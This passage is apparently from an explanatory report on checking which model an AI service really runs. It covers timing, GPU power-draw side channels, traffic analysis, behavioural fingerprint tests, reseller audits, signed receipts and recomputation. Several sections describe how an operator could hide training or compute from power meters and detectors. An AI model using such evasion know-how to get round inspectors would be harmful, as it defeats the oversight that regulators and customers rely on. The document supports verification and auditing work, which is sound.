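Li asked 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and calibrated the scores on 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights. Scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size. The size estimates are coarse, with a 90% range of about threefold in either direction, so the range for an estimate of 70 billion weights is about 23 billion to 210 billion. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses a similar idea to get a lower bound on a model's size from how well it continues famous texts.

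This is a good defence against a cheap model sold under an expensive name, provided the questions go unnoticed and the model has to answer from memory. A small model with a search tool could look up the answers, and a different large model could also pass. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because Li found that refusals can hide tens of percentage points of a model's knowledge.

Hard reasoning tasks are less useful for judging size, because developers keep fitting more reasoning skill into smaller models. Li cites a comparison in which a 7-billion-weight model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-weight model from 2023 on standard tests. A high score on hard mathematics problems directly supports a provider's claim that its service can solve them, but if the provider claims to run a particular model, the score only rules out models too weak to achieve it.

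### The timing of tokens

A customer can time a service's responses with an ordinary account. To generate a token, the machine has to read the model's weights from memory, and when it serves one user at a time this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic. For a model that uses all its weights for every token, the shortest possible time per token is therefore about

t = number of weights × bytes per weight / memory bandwidth

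*HARISSA* (2026), a study of small models on local hardware, gives times for four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 on one NVIDIA A40. This chip has 48 gigabytes of memory and can read about 696 gigabytes a second. The table compares the measured times with times calculated from the formula, assuming 2 bytes per weight.

| Weights | Memory needed at 16 bits | Shortest time per token | Measured time per token |
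|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 4 GB | 5.7 ms | 7.9 ms |
| 4 billion | 8 GB | 11.5 ms | 17.1 ms |
| 9 billion | 18 GB | 25.9 ms | 30.5 ms |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 77.6 ms | 49.6 ms |

The first three models behave as expected, but the fourth is too fast for a model with 16-bit weights. It also wouldn't fit in the chip's memory at that precision, although *HARISSA* gives a 16-bit format for all the measurements. At 8 bits, the weights would take up 27 gigabytes and the shortest possible time would be 39 milliseconds, which is consistent with both the chip's memory and the measured time. The 27-billion-weight model was probably quantized, and the stated format may refer only to the calculations. A radar echo can expose this kind of contradiction, but finding this one required knowing the chip and knowing that it was handling one request at a time.

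Timing is much less useful for checking the name. In the same measurements, Cogito v1, an 8-billion-weight model from another developer, took 28.0 milliseconds per token, or 3.5 milliseconds per billion weights, compared with 3.4 for the 9-billion-weight Qwen.

A customer of a commercial service doesn't know which chip runs the model or how heavily it is loaded. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) describes how providers trade speed against cost when they choose how many GPUs (the chips that run most AI models) to use and how many requests to process together. The same model can therefore be fast on one service and slow on another.

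A provider can also easily slow down a small model. The 2-billion-weight Qwen would match the speed of the 9-billion-weight one if it waited an extra 22.6 milliseconds before each token. The delay works like a late transponder reply, so timing resembles secondary radar more than primary. Speeding up a large model is much harder, so an unexpectedly fast response is better evidence than a slow one, though it could mean a smaller model, quantization, better hardware or software that produces several tokens at once.

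Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, measured the delay before the first token instead. During this delay the model processes the prompt, and for long prompts the work grows with the square of the prompt's length. They modelled the delay T as

T = β × L × ℓ² × d + α

where L is the number of layers in the model, ℓ is the prompt's length in tokens, and d is the hidden dimension, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. They found β and α by timing models of known design. To estimate d, they used the probabilities that some APIs return with each token. They could then solve for L and work out an approximate number of weights.

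They tried the method on 32 open models with up to 30 billion weights. Their estimates of the hidden dimension were off by 23% on average. For models with more than 3 billion weights, their estimates of the number of layers and weights were off by about 53% when they had an accurate hidden dimension. An error of that size would make an 8-billion-weight model look like it had roughly 4 or 12 billion. For smaller models, the error often exceeded 100%.

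The timing step needs about 10 million tokens, which would cost $10 at an illustrative price of $1 per million. Estimating the hidden dimension typically takes about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at that price.

The method also depends on β, which reflects the provider's chips and software as well as the model. If the provider's hardware takes twice as long for the same work, the estimated number of layers doubles. Even on the researchers' own equipment, the Qwen 3.5 models needed a different β from the others. A customer might have to identify the model's family before trusting the estimate of its size, whereas a controller can measure an aircraft's distance without knowing its type.

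### The power a machine draws

Customers who use an AI system through an API cannot measure how much power it draws. Measuring it requires a sensor in the data centre, so this check suits a regulator, a treaty inspector or an auditor with a contract that allows it. The sensor also has to belong to the checker. GPUs report their own power use, but those readings are cooperative reports, because software under the operator's control collects them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that an operator could invent these figures or replay ones recorded during permitted work.

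Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the supply cables of a single NVIDIA H200 GPU and recorded the current ten million times a second. They collected 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open models and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier then identified whether the GPU was training a model, running one or doing something else. It was right 97% of the time on models it had not seen. Training stands out mainly because updating the weights leaves a distinctive pattern in the current. Some attempts to disguise training made it harder to detect.

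The result is promising for regulators who want to find unreported training, but less so for identifying a model from its power draw, because the classifier must have relied largely on patterns that different models share. Other physical signals may carry more detail. Researchers have recovered the architecture of neural networks from the magnetic field around a GPU, though not when an operator was trying to hide it. Knowing the architecture may still not identify the model, because many models share one.

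*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) came closer to the way controllers use radar by comparing the current with what the operator had declared. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 and fitted a detector only to recordings of declared work, in which the GPU was idle or a small language model was reading prompts or generating text. The detector flagged anything that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

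An alarm means only that the work was undeclared. Ordinary computing unrelated to AI kept the alarm on 99.8% of the time. The detector also needs a complete and honest set of reference recordings. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the alarm stayed on for 99.97% of idle time, which an inspector would soon notice. But when the recordings included training, the detector could fail to raise an alarm for hidden training.

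Inspectors would therefore have to watch the operator make the recordings on several days. With a reference taken from about four minutes of one run, the alarm flagged 11% of the rest of that run and 29% of the same work on other days. Kimpson used the same 168-million-weight design throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether the alarm would sound if an operator replaced one declared model with another, which a customer worried about substitution would need to know.

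Power is also a surprisingly poor guide to how much computing a machine has done. The energy E that a machine uses over a period is

E = r × C + E₀

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, r is the average energy per operation and E₀ is the energy for everything else. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured r on an NVIDIA A100, an older GPU. It ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule. Changing the number format alone made a 13.5-fold difference. A thousand joules of computing energy could therefore represent 51 trillion operations or 1,270 trillion. Quantization changes the energy per operation, but a meter that shows only the total cannot separate this from a change in the amount of work.

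Kimpson and colleagues then calculated how much work an operator could hide from such a meter. Even if an inspector had confirmed the declared work and its number format, in the worst case the hidden work could reach 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in that format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster format. In a demonstration, they hid work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity.

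The inspector could lower the worst case to about 0.34 by rerunning the declared work on trusted hardware to learn how much energy it should take. But the inspector would also need to know the chip's clock speed, which the meter doesn't show. The researchers used the GPU's own energy counter in the lab, and they expect an external meter to leave more uncertainty because it would also pick up cooling and power-conversion losses.

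*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 10,000 H100-class GPUs in a building draw about 10 megawatts, and notes that a load of this size does not by itself identify an AI facility. The rhythm of the load may reveal more, because in large training runs many GPUs alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this pattern and found that a meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Other equipment with a similar cycle would also trigger the detector, and nobody has yet tested the method on measurements from a real facility of this kind.

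Getting access to AI systems may be harder than building the sensors to monitor them. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI systems in use and judged that 15 already had a basis in commercial technology, but that none was adequate against a company or agency running models with the resources of a state.

### The traffic a service carries

Encryption hides the content of a conversation but not the time, size and direction of each data packet. The customer, an internet provider or anyone else on the route can record these. *LLMs Have Rhythm* (Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) proposed identifying the model from the gaps between tokens in this traffic.

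Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tested the idea on a much larger scale. They sent each of 60 prompts 100 times to each of ten open models, for a total of 60,000 exchanges. A classifier that had only the packet data identified the model with 97.7% accuracy. With 20 models to choose from, accuracy was still 92%.

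This is strong evidence that physical measurements can sometimes reveal a name. The classifier even distinguished two models that it could not have told apart by size, because both were built on the same 14-billion-weight Qwen base. One of them had extra training in scientific reasoning.

However, much of the evidence in the packets comes from the answers. The server sent each piece of text as a separate message, so the packet sizes reflected the lengths of the words. With only timing information, the classifier was 66.5% accurate, compared with 95.7% with the full set of features in the same test. A customer who can already read the answer learns much less from packet sizes than an eavesdropper does.

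Some of the evidence may come from the model's name. The smallest burst of packets in a response was almost constant in size for each model, and the ten models had eight different values among them. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that records added by the server could explain this. Many servers put the model's name in every message they stream, so a longer name would make a larger packet. If so, the classifier was partly measuring the length of a cooperative report. Repeating the experiment with the name removed from the messages would show whether it was.

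The classifier also had to choose from a fixed list of ten models, so it would have given one of those names to an eleventh. All the models ran on the researchers' own server, and the results describe complete services rather than models alone, so the same weights on another host could produce a different pattern. Instructions added around the prompt cut accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%. A customer could reasonably use this method to notice that a familiar service has changed, but using it to name an unfamiliar one would be much riskier.

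Traffic is better at revealing what people use a model for. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or inferred the topics of encrypted conversations with 28 models, often with near-perfect accuracy. Pouryousef and colleagues distinguished six types of task, such as summarising and writing code, 67% of the time from the responses alone, compared with 17% for guessing. A monitoring scheme that collected such data would therefore need to protect users' privacy.

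An inspector can learn little about training from traffic observed outside a data centre. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the distinctive exchanges between machines happen on the internal network, so an inspector would need access to that network to record them.

### Matching a measurement to a request

Power measurements can show that a machine is busy and whether it is training, but they give a poor estimate of how much computing it does. Timing can give a rough size if the checker knows the hardware. Traffic can suggest a name, but only from a list of services that somebody has already recorded. The expectation that these measurements would show that something is running and roughly how large it is, but not its name, is therefore only partly right.

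Controllers can also match an echo to a transponder reply by position, which an AI inspector can't do. Anthropic's routing fault in 2025 went on for weeks before the company found it. A customer's request might go to any of thousands of machines, so even a perfect power reading from one GPU doesn't help a customer whose request went to another.

An inspector could adapt the ordered turn by having a customer send long requests at irregular times and looking for the same pattern in the power draw of the machine that was supposed to answer them. None of the power experiments described here tried this. On a busy server, other customers' requests would partly hide the pattern. Even a clear match would show only which machine had processed the requests, so the inspector would still have to find out which model it was running.

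## Testing a model's identity through its answers

A customer with only an API account can still put the same prompts to two services and compare the answers. Identifying a model usually takes more than one answer, but a few hundred are often enough because they reveal a *behavioural fingerprint*, a statistical pattern that helps tell one model from another.

Such a test can either identify which known model is answering or check whether the system is the same as a reference. Identification requires recorded answers from many models and gives the name of the closest one. The check requires answers only from a trusted copy of the claimed model, and it shows whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. A customer who suspects a reseller of swapping models may want a name. Finding out whether the system has changed requires the comparison with a reference, which can also detect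 differences caused by quantization or a new system prompt.

### How to run a test

1. **Get reference answers.** For an open model, run the published weights. For a closed model bought from a reseller, use the developer's own API.
2. **Choose prompts.** Good prompts draw different answers from different models and look like ordinary requests.
3. **Collect samples.** Send the prompts to both services with the same temperature and length limit, in random order and at different times of day.
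4. **Compute a statistic.** This is a single number that measures how far apart the two sets of answers are.
5. **Set a threshold.** Choose it before seeing the results, from how much the reference model's answers vary among themselves.
6. **Repeat.** A provider can change the system after the test, even under a fixed name.

Suppose the prompt asks for a number from 1 to 10. The reference model answers "7" 60% of the time, and a cheaper substitute does so 45% of the time. In 100 answers, an honest service should give about 60 sevens, with a standard deviation of

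√(100 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 4.9

The substitute gives 45 sevens on average, 15 fewer than an honest service, a difference of about 3.1 standard deviations. If the customer flags any service that gives 50 sevens or fewer, they will flag an honest service about 3% of the time and this substitute about 87% of the time.

This calculation treats the 60% as exact. If it comes from only 100 reference answers, both counts vary by chance, and the gap shrinks to about 2.1 standard deviations. A customer who can run the reference model cheaply should therefore collect many more answers from it than from the service.

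A customer who ran the test every day on an honest service would get about ten false alarms a year. Rerunning it with fresh answers after each alarm removes most of them, since an honest service would fail twice in a row less than once in 1,000 attempts.

### Finding the closest known model

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) designed *LLMmap* for security testers who want to know which model an application such as a chatbot uses. It sends the application eight prompts and converts each prompt and answer into a list of numbers. A small neural network, trained on answers from 42 models, then identifies the model. It was right more than 95% of the time without being given the application's system prompt or sampling settings.

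The researchers looked for prompts whose answers differ between models but stay similar when a model's system prompt changes. Asking for the model's name works poorly. Questions about its training can work well even when the answer is made up. For example, a model asked for the size of its training set often gives a made-up figure, and that figure tends to differ between models.

The basic version can only answer with one of its 42 names, even for a model outside that list. A second version produces a fingerprint that the tester can compare with those in a growing collection, judging each match by the distance between fingerprints.

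Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured LLMmap's error rates as part of *Real Money, Fake Models*, an audit of resellers. They set up three services that ran the advertised model and three that ran a different one. LLMmap wrongly flagged the services running the advertised model in 3% of trials and missed the substitutes in 5%.

LLMmap does much worse at tracing a modified model to its origin. In *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), it ranked the right parent model first for only 5 of 22 suspect models, and among the top three for 11. It is also poorly suited to detecting quantization, because a fingerprint that survives a change of system prompt will often survive small rounding errors in the weights.

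### Comparing whole answers with a reference

Model Equality Testing doesn't try to name the model. In the main experiments of Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), a model had to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia text for up to 50 tokens each, about ten times per fragment. The similarity k of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The distance between the two services is

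MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 × E[k(x, y)]

where x and x′ are two reference answers, y and y′ are two answers from the service, and E is the average over such pairs. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. If both services run the same system, an answer from one resembles an answer from the other as much as it resembles its own neighbours, and the terms cancel.

Suppose every answer in the number example is "7" or "3", and k is 1 if two answers agree and 0 if they don't. Two reference answers agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and two substitute answers with probability 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505. A reference answer and a substitute answer agree with probability 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.49. The distance is therefore 0.52 + 0.505 − 2 × 0.49 = 0.045.

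To judge whether a distance is too large to be due to chance, the customer can pool the two sets of answers, split them at random into two new sets, and compute the distance again. The customer repeats this a thousand times and flags the service if the original distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones. An honest service would then fail about one test in 20.

The method flagged quantized and watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of trials. It flagged every swap between models of different families, but only 75% of swaps between the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1. In the reseller study's controlled trial, the method missed 18.7% of substitutes and LLMmap missed 5%, with similar rates of false alarms.

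Because this test compares answers position by position, trivial formatting differences can change its result. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that the test flagged a Hugging Face service running Mistral 7B in every trial. The service was dropping a space at the start of each answer. When they put the space back, the test flagged it in only 21% of trials.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, proposes a method that sends the service 100 prompts from real users' conversations, once each, so the traffic looks ordinary. A local copy of the claimed model answers each prompt 100 times.

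The test scores every answer by how predictable the local model finds it. At each token, the local model ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that actually appear. If the service's answer scores higher than 83 of the 100 local answers, its position is 0.83. When the service runs the same model, its answer is just one more draw from the same source, so every position from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The test sorts the n positions from lowest to highest, r₁ to rₙ, and computes

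ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

With 100 prompts, the sorted positions should lie near 0.005, 0.015, 0.025 and so on. A large ω² means that they bunch together somewhere.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that went to a substitute from none to all, and averaged the detection rate over that range. The averages for 4-bit copies of three models were 39%, 59% and 64%. For 8-bit copies they were between 5% and 13%, while flagging services at random 5% of the time would score 5%. The low detection rate for 8-bit copies is a serious gap, since some commercial hosts run 16-bit models at 8 bits.

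### Comparing single choices

Shorter answers can still reveal a lot about which model gave them. The 40 prompts in *One Token Is Enough* are ten requests, such as naming a random colour, city or number, each written in four languages. Models don't choose randomly when asked to, and their biases differ. Asked in English for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max gave 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. These differences are much larger than the gap between 60% and 45% in the worked example, so detecting them takes far fewer answers.

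The test's 7.3% error rate is an *equal error rate*, measured at the threshold where the test accepts impostors at the same rate as it rejects genuine models. A stricter threshold catches more impostors but rejects more genuine models. The equal error rate was 23.3% with a single prompt and 10.6% with eight prompts and about 120 requests. The same data can also help identify a model's family, though not reliably. The closest fingerprint belonged to the right family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% for guessing.

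The 7.3% comes from splitting one collection of answers in half, so the reference and the test usually involved the same hosts. Customers are more likely to take a reference from one host and test another. In that case, the chance that a genuine pair looked closer than an impostor pair fell from 97.1% to 88.0%. The study also excluded models that always reason before answering, including some flagship models.

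Hidden system prompts interfere with any test of wording. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proposed *AgentProv*, which looks instead at the tools a model chooses. An AI agent often has access to programs for sending email or booking meetings, and calls one by name. The test gives the agent several tools that do the same job, such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo Mail, and records which one it picks. It shuffles the tools so that a habit of picking the first one doesn't distort the result. Running 20 such situations 50 times each takes 1,000 requests and costs less than a dollar at typical prices.

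The statistic adds up the squared differences between the two sets of choice frequencies. For the "7" and "3" example, it is (0.60 − 0.45)² + (0.40 − 0.55)² = 0.045. This matches the earlier value because it is the same distance measure, applied to choices instead of passages.

AgentProv told apart all 630 pairs of different models in its main trial and raised no false alarms when comparing 36 models with themselves. Wang and colleagues then took five models and changed only the system message, using a single space, a short standard sentence or a 50-token customer-service prompt. AgentProv wrongly reported a different model in one of the 15 comparisons, the rank-based test in eight and Model Equality Testing in ten. The single space alone caused Model Equality Testing to flag three of the five models. Fifteen comparisons are too few to estimate AgentProv's error rate precisely, but it made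 far fewer errors than the other two tests.

These alarms are false only if the claim is about the model. A hospital that relies on an old safety test of the whole served system might find them useful.

### When only some requests go to a substitute

A provider can save money by sending a small share of its traffic to a cheaper model. If the substitute's answers are easy to recognise, the customer only has to receive one. With 5% of requests going to the substitute, the chance that 100 probes all miss it is

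0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

If a random 1% of requests go to a substitute model, the chance that 100 probes all miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The customer would need about 300 probes to reduce that chance to 5%. With sticky routing, as in Anthropic's 2025 fault, a customer's later requests tend to go to the same server as earlier ones, so one customer's probes might all miss the substitute no matter how many they sent.

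The problem is much harder when no single answer identifies the substitute. In the number example, sending 10% of requests to the substitute lowers the share of sevens from 60% to 58.5%. The gap is a tenth of its former size, so the customer needs 100 times as many answers, or 10,000, to get the same 3.1 standard deviations. Mixing also weakens AgentProv, which accepted a service as GPT-4o when half the requests went to GPT-4o mini, and another as GPT-5.4 when 60% went to GPT-5.4-mini.

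Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) tackled this problem in *API-TAIL* by looking for individual answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to write. Their test runs each answer through a local copy of the model and computes

z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

Here s is the surprise of a token, the negative logarithm of its probability. H is the average surprise of the model's own choice at that point, and σ² is the variance of that surprise. Suppose an answer has a total surprise of 60, while the model's own answers would average 36 with a standard deviation of 6. Then z is (60 − 36)/6 = 4, and the answer is suspicious.

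An honest provider can also raise the temperature, which makes all the answers more surprising. The test therefore first finds the temperature at which the batch's z values sum closest to zero, then counts the answers with z above 3. To set a limit for this count, the researchers ran the claimed model under 16 to 19 plausible configurations, including different temperatures and a default system prompt, and made the limit high enough for all of them to pass. In one of their settings, the limit was seven answers out of 200.

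The researchers tried the test on 26 services that they classed as honest, mostly based on what the providers said about themselves. No service had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. When 10% of 200 answers came from a substitute, the test raised an alarm at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. With the same broad allowance for honest variation, Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test detected none of the 10% mixtures they were tried on.

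The exceptions all involved an earlier release of the same model, and this sort of version change might be the one a customer most wants to detect. For long answers from one deployment of the earlier release, the detection rate never exceeded 7%, even when a quarter of 400 requests went to the substitute.

| Test | Requests to the service | What the customer needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
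| LLMmap | 8 | Recorded answers from many models | Quantization, and the origin of modified models |
| Model Equality Testing | About 250 | Answers from a trusted copy | Swaps within a family, and small mixtures |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 100 | The claimed model's weights | 8-bit quantization |
| *One Token Is Enough* | About 120 to 600 | Answers from a trusted copy | About one substitute in 14 at best; can't test models that must reason first |
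| *API-TAIL* | 200 | The claimed model's weights | Some earlier releases, and some 4-bit copies |
| AgentProv | 1,000 | A trusted copy that can call tools | Mixtures with about half the requests genuine |

### What tests of commercial services have found

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies, each advertised as running one of four Llama models. They counted a service as faithful if it matched the model with either 32-bit or 16-bit weights. Eleven services differed from both. These results are now dated and provide little evidence about how the same companies run newer models.

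Some of the differences were as large as those between separate models. Answers from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those produced with Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. They were also less varied than the reference answers, which a lower temperature could have caused without any change to the weights. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test even though it had disclosed that it used quantization, so a pass may not guarantee that a model is running at its original precision.

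Zhang and colleagues studied a riskier part of the market, unofficial resellers that offer closed models cheaply or in countries where the developers don't sell them. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models at each of three resellers, or 24 endpoints in all. LLMmap's closest match was the wrong model for 11 of them (45.83%). Another three matched the right model but at an unusually large distance from the official version.

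At the controlled trial's 3% false-alarm rate, we would expect fewer than one of the 24 to fail by accident. But that rate came from only three honest services in a laboratory, and real resellers may add prompts or change settings in ways the trial didn't include. The researchers also chose the three resellers partly for their popularity, so the percentage that failed doesn't describe resellers in general.

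The individual matches are also hard to interpret. At two resellers, the closest match for GPT-5 was GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights. But accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems fell by only 2 to 8 percentage points, and a model that small should have done far worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute may perform about as well as the claimed model on standard tasks. It seems at least as likely that these resellers sent different requests to different models, or that GLM-4-9B was only the closest listed match for a model LLMmap couldn't identify.

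Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.8% through Google's own API. The researchers guess that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money. A hospital that checked only which model it was using would have missed this drop in accuracy, which mattered more than most model substitutions.

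A failed test is good evidence that the answers differ from the reference by more than chance. It doesn't prove that the provider swapped the model, because quantization, a hidden prompt, a different temperature or a missing space can produce the same result. A close match to a particular alternative model makes a swap more likely, but doesn't show that anyone intended to deceive.

How much a failed test means also depends on how common swaps are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 services have swapped models, and the test misses 7.3% of swapped services and wrongly flags 7.3% of the others. It will flag about 46 of the 50, along with about 69 of the 950 that haven't swapped. Six in ten of the flagged services would not have swapped models, so a customer should run a second test of a different kind before accusing anyone.

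Tests of a model's identity often disagree. Wang and colleagues applied three tests to nine OpenRouter services offering open models. AgentProv accepted seven, the rank-based test two and Model Equality Testing one. Five of the nine services reported more input tokens than the researchers had sent. This suggests that they added hidden system prompts, which could explain many of the disagreements. But the token counts are also cooperative reports, since the services supply them, and nobody outside the companies knows which models were running.

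A pass means the test found no difference large enough to detect with that many answers, on those prompts, at that time. Resellers can change suppliers without notice, so Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to mix a few test prompts into their work every day or every few thousand requests. They also advise keeping the raw answers so that others can check them later.

### The case against relying on answers alone

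Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, argued that no widely usable software test could reliably catch a provider determined to substitute a cheaper model, partly because some substitutions can be almost undetectable. They trained classifiers to tell several models from their 8-bit copies, using 10,000 answers from each model and each copy. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Standard exam-style tests did little better. On one of them, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%.

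Model Equality Testing had some success detecting 8-bit copies of larger models, but when a service mixed its answers so that only 20% came from the copy, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same rate at which the test flags honest services. For smaller models, the detection rate stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the copy. Gao and colleagues had reported much better results against quantization, so a customer shouldn't assume that a published detection rate will hold for another model.

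Cai and colleagues also showed that a provider that doesn't disclose its temperature can blame a low score on random sampling. A customer can't avoid this problem by turning randomness off. When the researchers did so for 100 prompts, the services' answers never exactly matched those of a local copy, probably because of differences in hardware and software. A provider may also pass a known test by preparing for it.

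The strongest software check they found used the probabilities that some APIs return with each token, but many services don't offer them. They turned to attestation instead, which requires the provider's help.

Later work has answered part of this argument. The rank-based test detects many 4-bit copies from ordinary-looking prompts, and *API-TAIL* can often find a 10% mixture that older tests miss. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates what fraction of requests went to another model, and uses a small pilot to predict how many answers the audit will need. But *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) still rates the robustness of tests that use only answers as limited, and proposes checking the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services provide.

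The replies are most convincing for open models. A customer who can run the weights can now detect a complete swap for less than a dollar, and often a partial one, though 8-bit copies and neighbouring versions remain difficult to detect. A customer who buys a closed model through a reseller can use the developer's API as the reference. A customer who buys it directly from the developer has no outside copy to compare it with, and can only test whether the service's answers have changed.

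## Checks that need the provider's help: recomputation, attestation and cryptographic proof

A willing provider can give a customer much better evidence than its answers alone. It can sign each answer, or disclose the settings behind it so that somebody with a copy of the model can repeat the calculation. It can also run the model on hardware that reports which software it has loaded, or compute a proof that the answer came from a particular model. These methods are listed roughly from least to most work for the provider. Each requires the customer to trust something different: the provider itself for a signature, whoever holds the second copy of the weights for recomputation, the chip maker for attestation, and mainly mathematics for a proof.

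### Signatures and hidden marks

To sign a message digitally, the sender combines it with a secret key to produce a number. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that message. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes attaching a signed receipt to the answers of existing AI services. The receipt contains a hash of the customer's request and a hash of the answer. It can also include a random number chosen by the customer, which makes it harder to pass off an old receipt as new.

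Many services send an answer in pieces as the model writes it. For these, the receipt uses a chain of hashes:

chainᵢ = hash(chainᵢ₋₁, hash of piece i)

Changing, removing or reordering any piece changes the final value, so the customer can detect an answer that somebody edited or cut short.

Receipts would be most useful against resellers. If a developer signed its answers, a reseller that substituted a cheaper model could not produce the developer's signature. A reseller that secretly rewrote the prompt would have a signature for the altered request instead of the customer's. Some intermediaries have good reasons to change a request, such as adding a company's safety instructions, so Guan's format lets them sign a record of each change.

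A receipt offers little protection against the developer. Guan states that it doesn't prove which weights ran, or that the provider added no hidden prompt. Likewise, the checksum on a Mode S message can't detect a wrong entry. So far Guan has tested a prototype with a simulated provider and gateway.

An auditor can also hide a mark in the model's output. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, the auditor gives each model a secret list of words and trains a small add-on that makes the model use them more often when it summarises its reasoning. The auditor later counts the listed words in a summary and compares the count with what is normal for that model. The provider has to use the add-on for every summary, but the auditor doesn't need to see inside the running service. If the provider uses separate systems for the summary and the answer,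 the right model could write the summary and pass the check while a cheaper one writes the customer's answer.

### Recomputation

Someone who holds a trusted copy of the weights can check an answer by running the request and the answer through that copy and seeing whether it would have chosen the same tokens. The comparison is complicated because models usually choose tokens at random, and because different computers don't get exactly the same numbers even when they run the model correctly.

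Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, deal with the randomness by having the provider and the checker share a seed. Most modern serving software picks a token by adding random noise to the model's score for each candidate and taking the highest total:

total = ℓ + T × g

Here ℓ is the model's score, T is the temperature and g is the noise. The seed determines every value of g, so a checker who knows the seed can recreate the provider's random choices.

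The numerical differences come from rounding. A computer that keeps only three significant digits calculates (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 as 1.00, because each addition rounds back down. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.01. A GPU makes the same kind of error, but much smaller, and the order of its additions depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests it is processing together. Like the rounding errors from quantization, these differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and that changes the rest of the answer. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and gave 80 different answers.

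The checker avoids most of this problem by feeding the provider's finished answer into the trusted copy instead of generating a new one. At each position, the copy predicts the next token from the tokens the provider actually sent, so an early difference doesn't affect later comparisons. This is also faster than generating an answer, often by a factor of three to five, because the model can process all the tokens at once.

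Under these conditions, the provider and the checker agreed on more than 98% of tokens. Where they disagree, DiFR measures how far the provider's token was from winning:

δ = (total for the checker's token) − (total for the provider's token)

Suppose the temperature is 1 and the trusted copy scores "red" at 5.0 and "blue" at 4.2. The seed gives noise of 0.3 for "red" and 1.4 for "blue", so the totals are 5.3 and 5.6, and "blue" should win. A provider running a quantized copy gets slightly different scores, 5.2 and 4.0. Its totals are 5.5 and 5.4, so it sends "red". The checker records a δ of 0.3, the gap between the trusted copy's two totals. If honest machines differ by only about 0.01, rounding can't explain a gap that large, though it could explain one of 0.005.

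A single token is rarely enough to detect a misconfigured model, since such a model often agrees with the trusted copy on more than 95% of tokens. The checker therefore averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with averages from machines known to run the model as claimed.

Karvonen and colleagues report their results as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen batch of tokens from a faulty service scores higher than one from an honest service. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An AUC of 0.999 normally means the faulty batch scores higher 999 times in 1,000, but they used a stricter version that counts only thresholds at which the test flags at most 1% of honest batches.

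By this measure, DiFR detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. A checker can therefore judge a single fairly long answer. Tests that rely on answers alone usually have to pool many of them, and work poorly when only a few come from a substitute model. Smaller changes take more text to detect. When the provider kept the weights at 16 bits but stored the model's working memory of the conversation at 8 bits, reliable detection typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The tests of DiFR covered three open models with between 8 and 30 billion weights.

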